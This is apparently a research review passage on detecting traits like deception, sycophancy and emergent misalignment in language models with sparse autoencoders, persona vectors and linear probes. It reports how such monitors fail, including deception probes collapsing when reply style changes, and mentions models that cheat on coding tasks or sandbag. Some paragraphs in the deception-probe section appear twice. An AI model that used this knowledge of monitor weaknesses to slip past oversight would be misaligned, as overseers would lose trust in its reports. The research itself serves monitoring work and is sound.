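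The rarest entries may activate even less often than this kind of rule predicts. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the entries of three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B by how often they activate. The frequencies roughly followed a power law in the middle of the ranking but fell more steeply among the rarest entries. The sample was 100,000 tokens, which is too small to reliably measure entries that activate less than once per 100,000 tokens.

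A dictionary can capture a concept that has no entry of its own through a combination of other entries. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Similarly, several entries about flattery, false claims and the user's mood might together indicate sycophancy, but a developer who searches the dictionary for a single entry labelled "sycophancy" would not find it.

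A larger dictionary can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Claude's 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven. If a sycophancy feature splits the same way, a monitor that reads only one of the narrower features will miss the other kinds of sycophancy.

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad entry is still there and seems to work. It fails to activate in particular cases because a narrower entry now includes its direction. In the invented example, the agreement entry scored 4.2 on the reply about a medical claim but still ended up at zero. Training favors this because it penalizes two active entries more than one. An experimenter who looks only at the texts that activate the agreement entry would see nothing wrong, because the missing cases aren't among them. Chanin and colleagues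 studied absorption in 2024, in work on how dictionary features split.

Curved features, such as one a model represents as a position on a circle, could use up dictionary entries needed for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that they covered it with entries that each responded to a short arc. Adding entries shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, and the loss kept falling up to dozens of entries. If the circle represents something common, adding another entry for it can lower the training loss more than adding an entry for a rare trait.

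Michaud and colleagues worked out when this problem becomes serious. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i to the power −(1 + α), and that the loss on a feature with n dictionary entries is proportional to n to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary ten times as large increases the number of features found by a factor of only about 5.4. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took up most of the dictionary, and only 3 million features were found with 100 million entries.

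They leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. They were encouraged by one result from their toy data. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra entries soon stopped helping, so training no longer favoured using more of them to cover the curve.

Finally, some of the error remains even with very large dictionaries. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the autoencoder's error from the original activations. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unexplained part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active entries stayed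 the same. In the other layers they examined, it fell somewhat with dictionary size.

Engels and colleagues suspect that this nonlinear error does not consist only of features the dictionary has yet to learn. An autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linearly predictable part, and its entries were harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A developer whose dictionary fails on certain conversations may therefore gain little by training a bigger one. Allowing more active entries did reduce the nonlinear error, which fits the formula of Gao and colleagues, where the part without n shrinks as k grows.

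These losses affect only readouts that use the dictionary. A dense linear probe reads the original activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

### Trait features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o

Despite these problems, researchers have found features related to traits in large commercial models. Templeton and colleagues report features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying and deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Sycophancy corresponds to several features rather than one. Willison, in a post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes the paper's list, which includes a feature for sycophantic praise from the 1-million-feature dictionary, and features for sarcastic praise and "yeah, me too" empathy from the 34-million-feature dictionary.

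These features show that a large model's dictionary can have entries about a trait. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into that, because knowing about lies differs from telling them. A deception entry might activate when Claude summarises a spy novel, and a monitor would have to distinguish this from Claude deceiving its user.

They also had trouble measuring sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. They mostly tested the reverse, whether the concept is present when the feature activates. For four features with simple meanings, including the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, the texts that strongly activated the feature did match its label. Monitoring also needs sensitivity, because a feature that stays inactive on a deceptive reply fails to flag it.

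OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o links dictionary features to behaviour more directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an autoencoder of 2.1 million entries, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations as it processed pre-training text.

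The researchers ran the original GPT-4o and the misaligned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour, and ranked the dictionary entries by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 entries and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. The strongest was an entry called the "toxic persona", which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misaligned behaviour.

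The change in this one entry's average activation separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. The entry was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Their behaviour changed only when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. The entry was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model also scored zero on the misalignment test.

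This is good evidence that a large model can represent a trait sparsely, with a few dictionary features. Wang and colleagues classified whole models by comparing each with its original version, so they didn't test a monitor for individual conversations. The toxic persona feature also wasn't enough by itself, because steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and steering with one of those did produce more factual errors.

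Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading model could recognise it, and the training that caused it was short and narrow, so the relevant change was likely to stand out. A variant of the method that ranked entries using only the training data, without the misalignment questions, still put the toxic persona and three sarcasm entries in the top 100. But somebody would have to pick them out of that list as important.

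*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends this work to four models with public weights. Training on misaligned data again amplified a small set of persona features, and steering with single features could increase or reduce the misalignment. The study traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

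Dictionaries may have found these features because villains are common in web text, which gives a dictionary trained on ordinary text many examples to learn from. A trait that belongs mainly to AI assistants, such as privately suspecting that a conversation is a test, probably appears much less often in such text and may fall below the frequency threshold. The 2026 study's method also shows only which existing features become stronger or weaker. It would miss features that form during fine-tuning, for which the study suggests other tools.

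### Dictionary probes against dense probes

A developer who already has labelled examples can fit a linear probe to the activations. A dictionary would have to outperform that probe to be worth the effort as a monitor, and dictionaries mostly haven't done so.

The main comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used 113 classification datasets. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), they worked with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionary probes seemed to have an advantage when they used the highest activation of each entry anywhere in the text, while the dense probe read only the last token. This matters for traits because a sycophantic remark may come in the middle of a reply. But the advantage shrank when the dense probe also combined all the tokens using learned weights.

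The survey warns against attributing every disagreement in this literature to that one choice. Studies with more favourable results also differ in which entries they select, which classifier they use and where in the model they take their readings. Still, much of the apparent benefit in this comparison came from a weak baseline.

Better autoencoders have improved probe results only a little. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, when a probe may use only a few dictionary entries. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the improvement was marginal. These dictionaries had about 16,000 entries, far fewer than those for Claude and GPT-4, so a very large dictionary could still do better.

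In real models, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoder or the labels are at fault, because nobody knows the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from a known list of features. Dense linear probes recovered the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The information was therefore linearly readable, and the autoencoder lost some of it. But the probes were trained on 2 million labelled activations, far more than anybody has for a trait, so the gap may be a different size for traits.

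A decent score from a dictionary probe may also be weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated the model's own feature for a trait. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network, such as the decoder, keeps its random starting values. When probes could use five entries, these versions scored only 3 to 8% lower, which suggests that five largely arbitrary directions can do almost as well as five learned ones.

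*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail under distribution shift, when familiar features appear in new combinations. A feature that looks linearly readable in the fitting data may not be linearly readable in other combinations. The study's alternative is to find the few active features by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input, instead of using an encoder to estimate them in one step.

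Dictionaries still have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for and so there are no labels. Wang and colleagues say that the autoencoder gave them a list of hypotheses at once and let them progress faster than simpler methods did. Once they had found the toxic persona, they could have collected examples and fitted a dense probe for it.

### Model size or dictionary budget

For dictionary features, the budget (the dictionary size, the number of active entries and the training text) matters more directly than the size of the model. Across three dictionaries of different sizes for the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature split into eleven, and a group of earthquake features appeared in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the smallest. Increasing only the dictionary size leaves part of the error in place and can split an entry that used to work.

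Larger models need larger dictionaries and gain less from each additional entry, so a trait could seem to become less readable with scale only because the dictionary was too small. However, commercial developers have trained dictionaries with millions of entries and found trait features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whereas many of the comparisons with dense probes used smaller models and much smaller dictionaries. None of these studies follows one trait through several model sizes with dictionaries of comparable quality, so they can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary quality.

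Neurons can be studied without a dictionary, and model size itself affects how they represent features, but the direction of the effect depends on the feature. The Pythia results suggest that a larger model would have a dedicated neuron for some features and several specialised neurons for others. These results cannot be used to predict which would happen to sycophancy.

If a developer finds no sycophancy entry in the dictionary of a new, larger model, the easiest next step is to fit a dense probe to the same activations. If the probe detects sycophancy in new replies, the model still represents something that correlates with sycophancy, and the problem is in the dictionary or the search for the entry.

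## Dense trait directions in models of different sizes

A dense probe can work without a good dictionary, but only if the model represents the trait along some direction. Dense probes may work better on larger models, because these seem to represent more abstract concepts linearly. For example, a small model might have a direction for flattering words, while a larger one might also have a direction for telling users what they would like to hear. The best-known evidence is about the truth of statements, which isn't a behavioural trait but is abstract and has labels that are easy to check.

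### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to write thousands of short statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of two numbers. In some datasets, they negated these statements or joined two with "and" or "or". Three more datasets, adapted from earlier work, held more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims. For each statement, they recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark, where an earlier test had located information about the whole statement.

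The activations were first plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both types of statement.

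Marks and Tegmark suggest that opposite directions appear when a feature tracks truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. For example, a feature for close association would be active on both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. If this feature varies more than truth does, the direction that separates true from false statements will be reversed when the statements are negated.

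The researchers then fitted linear probes to one or two datasets and tested them on the others. The probes generalised better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words, whichever fitting method they used. The 13B model therefore has a direction that works for both numbers and translations, even though its two kinds of comparison point opposite ways in the plot. The 13B and 70B models may differ in how prominent truth is, rather than in whether a probe can find it. The clusters at 7B show only that other things varied more than truth, which could still have been represented there.

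A truth probe might also detect only whether text is plausible. To check this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to non-factual passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These plausibility probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must use more than plausibility. The models may also lack the relevant knowledge, which is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very probably understood, but the models did surprisingly poorly when asked to label statements after a few worked examples.

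The directions also depend on the layer. Within the 13B model, plain and negated city statements separated along opposite directions in early layers, perpendicular directions in later ones and finally the same direction. Comparing an early layer of a small model with a late layer of a large one could make this change look like an effect of size.

The apparent effect of model size also depends on how the direction is fitted. Mean-difference probes were less accurate than the alternatives at 7B but caught up at 13B and 70B. Steering showed a different pattern. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to the city statements and added them while the models judged false translations. Directions fitted with logistic regression moved the 13B model's answers 13% of the way to its answers for true translations, and the 70B model's 55% of the way. With mean-difference directions, the shift fell from 77%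 at 13B to 58% at 70B.

### Several truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, studied whether models have more than one direction for truth. They tested three Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. The researchers used a gradient search to look for up to five perpendicular directions such that adding a direction would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, removing it would make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither would affect its responses to unrelated instructions.

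To remove a unit direction r from an activation vector x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

They also tested random mixtures of the directions with non-negative weights. The set of all such mixtures is called a cone. The next table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100 | 100 | 54 | 43 | 27 |
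| Qwen2.5 3B | 99 | 45 | 67 | 79 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 100 |

A single direction worked at every model size, so the models differed only in how many directions were usable. In all five models, single directions worked best at a relative depth of 0.60 to 0.75, which is encouraging for anyone choosing a layer in a new model.

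The experiment tested whether directions could steer the model, not whether a trait could be read from them. A gradient search also has more dimensions to search in a wider model, so it may find extra directions that the model hardly uses by itself. If the model does use these directions, though, two researchers could extract quite different truth vectors from the same large model, and both vectors would work.

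Some of these directions may be more general than others. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* cites 2026 work by Ying and colleagues, who argue that models have truth directions ranging from general to subject-specific.

### How to extract a persona vector

Because researchers can't write a list of true and false statements for a behavioural trait, they have to get the model to show it. The persona-vector method automates this by having a second language model write opposing system prompts.

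For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the model to agree with the user at all costs, and the other to be honest even when honesty is unwelcome. The protocol uses five such pairs and 20 questions that could elicit the trait, and sets aside another 20 questions for testing. The model under study answers each question under both kinds of prompt.

A judge model then scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applies the method to user-designed chatbots, keeps only responses that score above 50 under the positive prompts or below 50 under the negative prompts. This removes cases where the model ignored its instructions.

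The experimenter next averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each response, then over all the responses in each group. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, takes the difference between the two group averages at each layer.

This produces one vector per layer, so the experimenter has to pick a layer. Experimenters often choose one in the middle or somewhat later, because steering works best there. The best layer for steering may not be the best for monitoring. In Gemma-3-27B, a direction for the model's preferences steered best at layer 23, while probes generalised best at layer 32.

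Anthropic tested the vectors as monitors, using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Before the model responded, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination were more active on prompts that led to responses with the trait. But the prompts also differed in how openly they asked for the trait, so a vector that detected only the request would also do well on this test.

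Another of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain this way. The researchers used the vectors to pick samples from a large set of real conversations, then trained models on those samples. Samples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector made the models more sycophantic than random samples did. This held even after a language model filtered out the openly sycophantic samples.

Anthropic tested two models of about the same size, so its results show that the method works in two model families but not whether it works better or worse in larger models.

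### Persona vectors during pretraining

A trait vector can also change while a model stays the same size. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-3-7B. They repeated the work on Apertus-8B.

Base models, which have had no post-training, don't reliably follow system prompts. So the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and let the model continue a sentence about him, such as one about what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

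Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Evil reached its full steering effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

The earliest vectors could steer the finished model, including its post-trained versions, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. (Cosine similarity is the overlap between two vectors after scaling both to length 1.) However, steering towards evil and sycophancy became much weaker when the developers post-trained OLMo-3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

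These are all steering results, so they don't show how well a monitor would read the traits at each stage. But they show that the amount of training alone affects a trait vector, so a comparison between a small and a large model should match both training and extraction method.

### Size and instruction tuning

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the seven sizes had a base version and an instruct version, which its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

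For comparison, the researchers used questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had filled in. The questionnaires measure 16 characteristics, including empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. Some of these tend to occur together in people, and they wanted to see whether the corresponding directions in a model were arranged in the same way.

To get a direction for loneliness, for instance, the researchers gave the model two profiles, one with the highest possible answers to the loneliness questions and one with the lowest, both with random answers to the other questions. They asked the model open-ended questions under each profile and took the difference between the average activations. Sixteen such directions have 120 pairwise cosine similarities, which they correlated with the 120 correlations in the student data. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns match perfectly.

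In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the result was near zero with or without instruction tuning. It was 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct. No base model exceeded 0.14, and the Qwen 14B base model reached 0.13. Correcting for similar wording in the questionnaires hardly changed the results, so similar wording doesn't explain the match.

This design separates size from tuning fairly well. Comparing the two versions of Qwen 14B holds size constant, and all models received the same plain-text prompts, without the usual chat formatting. Neither size nor tuning was enough by itself. However, the developers may not have tuned every size in the same way, so the trend among instruct models could partly reflect differences in tuning.

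The near-zero results are harder to interpret. Hsu and colleagues caution that the directions they extracted from small models were unreliable, and noisy directions would hide a human-like pattern even if the model had one. Base models may also be worse at answering open-ended questions in line with a questionnaire profile. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using prompts written for base models. They steered with single vectors and didn't compare a whole set with human data, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But instruction tuning may make the traits easier to elicit without creating the representations.

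A second experiment supports this reading. Hsu and colleagues gave nine of the models a student's real answers to one questionnaire and recorded the activations just before the model answered a question from a different one. They fitted linear probes to these activations to predict the student's real answer to that question. The correlations between the predicted characteristics resembled those in the student data at every size, with a match of 0.73 for Qwen 0.5B Instruct and 0.84 for Qwen 14B Instruct. The match was 0.82 for both base models in this test.

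Information about the students was therefore linearly readable even in the smallest model, but the predictions for individuals weren't very accurate. In Llama 8B Instruct, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of only 0.29. The researchers warn that their probes exaggerate how strongly characteristics go together. Shuffling the activations removed most of the effect, so the probes did use information about the individual students.

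Even if a mean difference from prompts gives no useful persona vector in a small or untuned model, the trait may still be readable with a probe fitted to labelled examples.

### Preferences in two larger models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered each model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that task. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the end of the task prompt.

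On new tasks, the probe's predicted utilities correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics excluded from the probe's training data, the correlations fell to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. In both models, the probe outperformed one that used only a separate model's representation of the text, so its accuracy didn't come only from identifying popular kinds of task.

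The same direction also separated true statements from false ones without refitting, though less well in the larger model. The average scores of true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

These results show that a dense probe can work well in models far larger than 8 billion parameters. They can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in developer and design. Qwen-3.5-122B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to its width.

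### How one trait can have several vectors

For monitoring, the direction must also stay useful when the conversation changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while the model played personas other than its default assistant. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed considerably with the persona. Probes also differed in how well they worked, so a probe fitted to the default assistant may work less well when a user gets the model to play another role.

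The extraction method affects the vector even when the trait and the model stay the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B, one each using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, and the result was similar for Apertus-8B. The choice of judge model mattered much less. When they repeated the extraction with another judge, the vectors for the same format had similarities of 0.93 or more.

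A similarity just below 0.5 is still far above chance, since two random directions at a width of 4,096 typically overlap by about 0.016. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but probably not to 0.5. The vectors also steered the model in the other formats, except that the dialogue vector had no statistically significant effect on stories. The vectors brought out different kinds of evil, and sadism was very rare with the dialogue vector.

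Preferences seem more stable at first. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B play six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadistic character. A probe fitted to the default assistant predicted every persona's preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did. For the sadistic character, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the persona's preferences, compared with −0.15 for the assistant's preferences. Steering along the assistant's direction also changed the choices of all six personas.

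But the probes had very different weights. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each persona, and the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.09. Cosine similarity compares the probes' weights, while transfer depends on their scores, so probes can transfer despite a low similarity. Suppose activations have three independent entries, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. Two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92 because the first entry varies much more than the others.

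Two steering vectors can also share one component and differ in another. If the shared component and the two specific components are equal in length and perpendicular to each other, the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.5. Each vector's projection onto the shared direction is 71% of its length, so both can steer the same trait. The specific components might account for the different kinds of evil.

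So trait vectors can differ a lot between personas while information about preferences still partly carries over. When Gilg and colleagues applied one persona's probe to another persona, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the first persona's preferences (0.67) than with the second's (0.43).

Even a perfectly shared preference direction could mislead a monitor. Gemma's probe scored harmless responses higher than harmful ones under the default assistant, but scored harmful ones higher under the sadistic persona. The probe appears to track what the current persona favours, so a developer couldn't use a high score as a sign that a response is safe.

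### Combining personas

One remedy is to fit the probe on several personas, so that it relies on what they share. Gilg and colleagues tried this with 2,000 training tasks in total. The average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* fits probes only along directions in which personas differ. For deception, the study had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. It averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones and placed the default assistant near the honest group.

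The probes used the first three directions. Some lost accuracy on the dataset they came from in exchange for better transfer to others. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the persona directions narrowed this gap. Results were broadly similar in Llama 3-8B.

Combining sources doesn't always help. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pooled their descriptions, dialogues and stories into one evil vector, which steered OLMo-3 about as well on average as the vector from descriptions alone.

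It is also unclear whether directions become more widely shared as models grow. The LLaMA-2 results suggest that they do, at least for truth, but Gilg and colleagues raise the opposite possibility for preferences. When they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the assistant's probe failed almost completely, with a correlation of −0.10. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for the original model still carried some information about eleven versions fine-tuned to have different characters. They suggest that a smaller model may fit the preferences of different personas into shared directions, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. This remains a guess, because the two experiments also used different characters, training data and model designs.

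### Which studies vary only size

The next table lists the studies by whether they apply the same method to models of clearly different sizes.

| Study | Parameters | Subject | Size varied with the method fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Truth of statements | Yes, in one family |
| Yu and colleagues | 2 to 14 billion | Truth of statements | Yes, in two families |
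| Hsu and colleagues | 0.5 to 14 billion | Psychological characteristics | Yes, in two families |
| *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* | 3 and 8 billion | Deception and sycophancy | Yes, but only two sizes |
| Anthropic | 7 and 8 billion | Character traits | No |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | Character traits | No |
| Gilg and colleagues | 8, 27 and 122 billion | Preferences | No, each model is from a different family |

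Only Marks and Tegmark use a fixed method on models above 14 billion parameters, and they studied truth. The one study that uses a fixed method for deception and sycophancy stops at 8 billion.

A fairly simple experiment is still missing for sycophancy. Researchers could extract a vector from every size of one model family, using the same prompts, judge and relative depth, and test each one on new conversations with several personas. A probe fitted to labelled replies at each size would show whether a weak vector is due to the model or to the prompts. For deception, researchers have at least fitted probes across the Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

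The search for the best layer excluded the first 30% of layers, where a probe might simply detect the system prompt. On held-out factual questions, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

On clean data, every layer beyond a relative depth of 0.3 scored above 0.996 in every model, so the choice of "best" layer was close to arbitrary. It was layer 8 of 26 in the 1B model, 33 of 34 in the 4B model, 23 of 48 in the 12B model and 27 of 62 in the 27B model. The later tests reused these layers, and the choice matters a lot for their results.

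The models also often failed to lie. A simple text search found the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the replies to the deceptive prompt. For instance, the 4B model was supposed to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, but it answered "beaver". Kumar kept such replies in the data and scored them separately.

The probe detected these failed lies about as well as the successful ones. The AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones in the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. A probe that detected false answers should do badly on the failed lies, because they are as true as the honest replies. The text search makes mistakes (it counted a reply with "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII"), but a few wrong labels wouldn't explain such similar scores.

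The successful and failed lies both followed an instruction to lie. The probe may detect an intention to deceive that the instruction creates, or just a trace of the instruction. Kumar thinks the second is more likely. This is a serious limitation for a monitor, because a deployed model that deceives its user usually has no such instruction in its prompt.

Kumar did rule out one other correlate, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of the probe's score that tracked this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004 on any dataset.

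## Deception probes from 1 to 27 billion parameters

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a May 2026 paper by Sachin Kumar, tested probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect at every size on clean data, but they failed when the writing style changed, most completely in the largest model. Judging by the paper's own numbers, model size probably has little to do with this failure, so the result may not mean that probes will work worse on frontier models.

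### Lies on request

Kumar built three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In the first, the model answers factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for a deliberately false answer. The second contains role-play scenarios in which a character has to deceive someone. The third is based on MASK, a benchmark of cases where a model's stated answer contradicts what it seems to believe. A planned fourth dataset on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) failed because filtering left at most one usable example per model.

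Kumar recorded the residual stream at the last token of each reply and fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, because a probe there might simply detect the system prompt. On held-out factual questions, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

Every layer beyond a relative depth of 0.3 scored above 0.996 in every model, so the choice of "best" layer on clean data is close to arbitrary. The best layer was layer 8 of 26 in the 1B model, 33 of 34 in the 4B model, 23 of 48 in the 12B model and 27 of 62 in the 27B model.

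The models also often failed to lie. A simple text search found the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the replies to the deceptive prompt. For instance, when told to lie and asked which mammal builds a lodge, the 4B model still answered "beaver". Kumar kept such replies in the data and scored them separately.

The probe did about equally well on successful and failed lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4B model and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. If it detected false answers, it should have done badly on the failed lies, because they give the same correct answer as the honest replies. The text search makes mistakes (it counted a reply with "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII"), but a few wrong labels wouldn't explain such similar scores.

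Both the successful and failed lies follow an instruction to lie. The probe may detect an intention to deceive that the instruction creates, or just a trace of the instruction. Kumar thinks the second is more likely. This is a serious limitation for a monitor, since a deployed model that deceives its user usually has no such instruction in its prompt.

Kumar did rule out one other correlate, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing everything in the activations that tracked this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004 on any dataset.

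### Eight styles and a change of layer

Kumar next tested the probes trained on the factual questions on replies in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Kumar kept the system prompt's instruction to answer honestly or falsely and added a sentence about the style. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probe had learned.

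In a second experiment, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the fitting data for the 4B and 27B models. The average AUROC on the other four styles was then 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the poor results at 27B came entirely from narrow fitting data.

For comparison, the second experiment also included ordinary probes fitted without any of the extra styles. The table gives their average over all eight styles.

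| Model | Clean data | Ordinary probe, first test | Ordinary probe, second test | Probe with extra styles, on unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | – | – |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.91 | 0.979 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | – | – |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.92 | 0.983 |

At 27B, the ordinary probe rose from chance in the first test to 0.92 in the second, without any training on styled replies. On robotic replies, it rose from 0.429 to 0.998. According to the paper, the second experiment read layer 34 of this model instead of layer 27. On the four unseen styles, scores improved by about 0.50 from the first test to the augmented probe, and the extra fitting data contributed only 0.06 of that. If the change of layer explains the rest, a poor choice of layer caused most of the collapse.

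Some difference between the two experiments other than the change of layer may also have contributed. The 4B probe improved too, from 0.759 to 0.91, and the paper reports no change of layer for that model.

The ordinary probes for the 4B and 27B models were about equally robust in the second test. The claim that probes become more fragile with size therefore rests only on the first test, which used one nearly arbitrary layer per model. Testing the styled replies at every layer would show whether the claim holds beyond those layers.

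### One direction or many

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. Part of the evidence comes from probes limited to the first k principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across the four models with k = 1 and was above 0.90 in all of them with k = 5.

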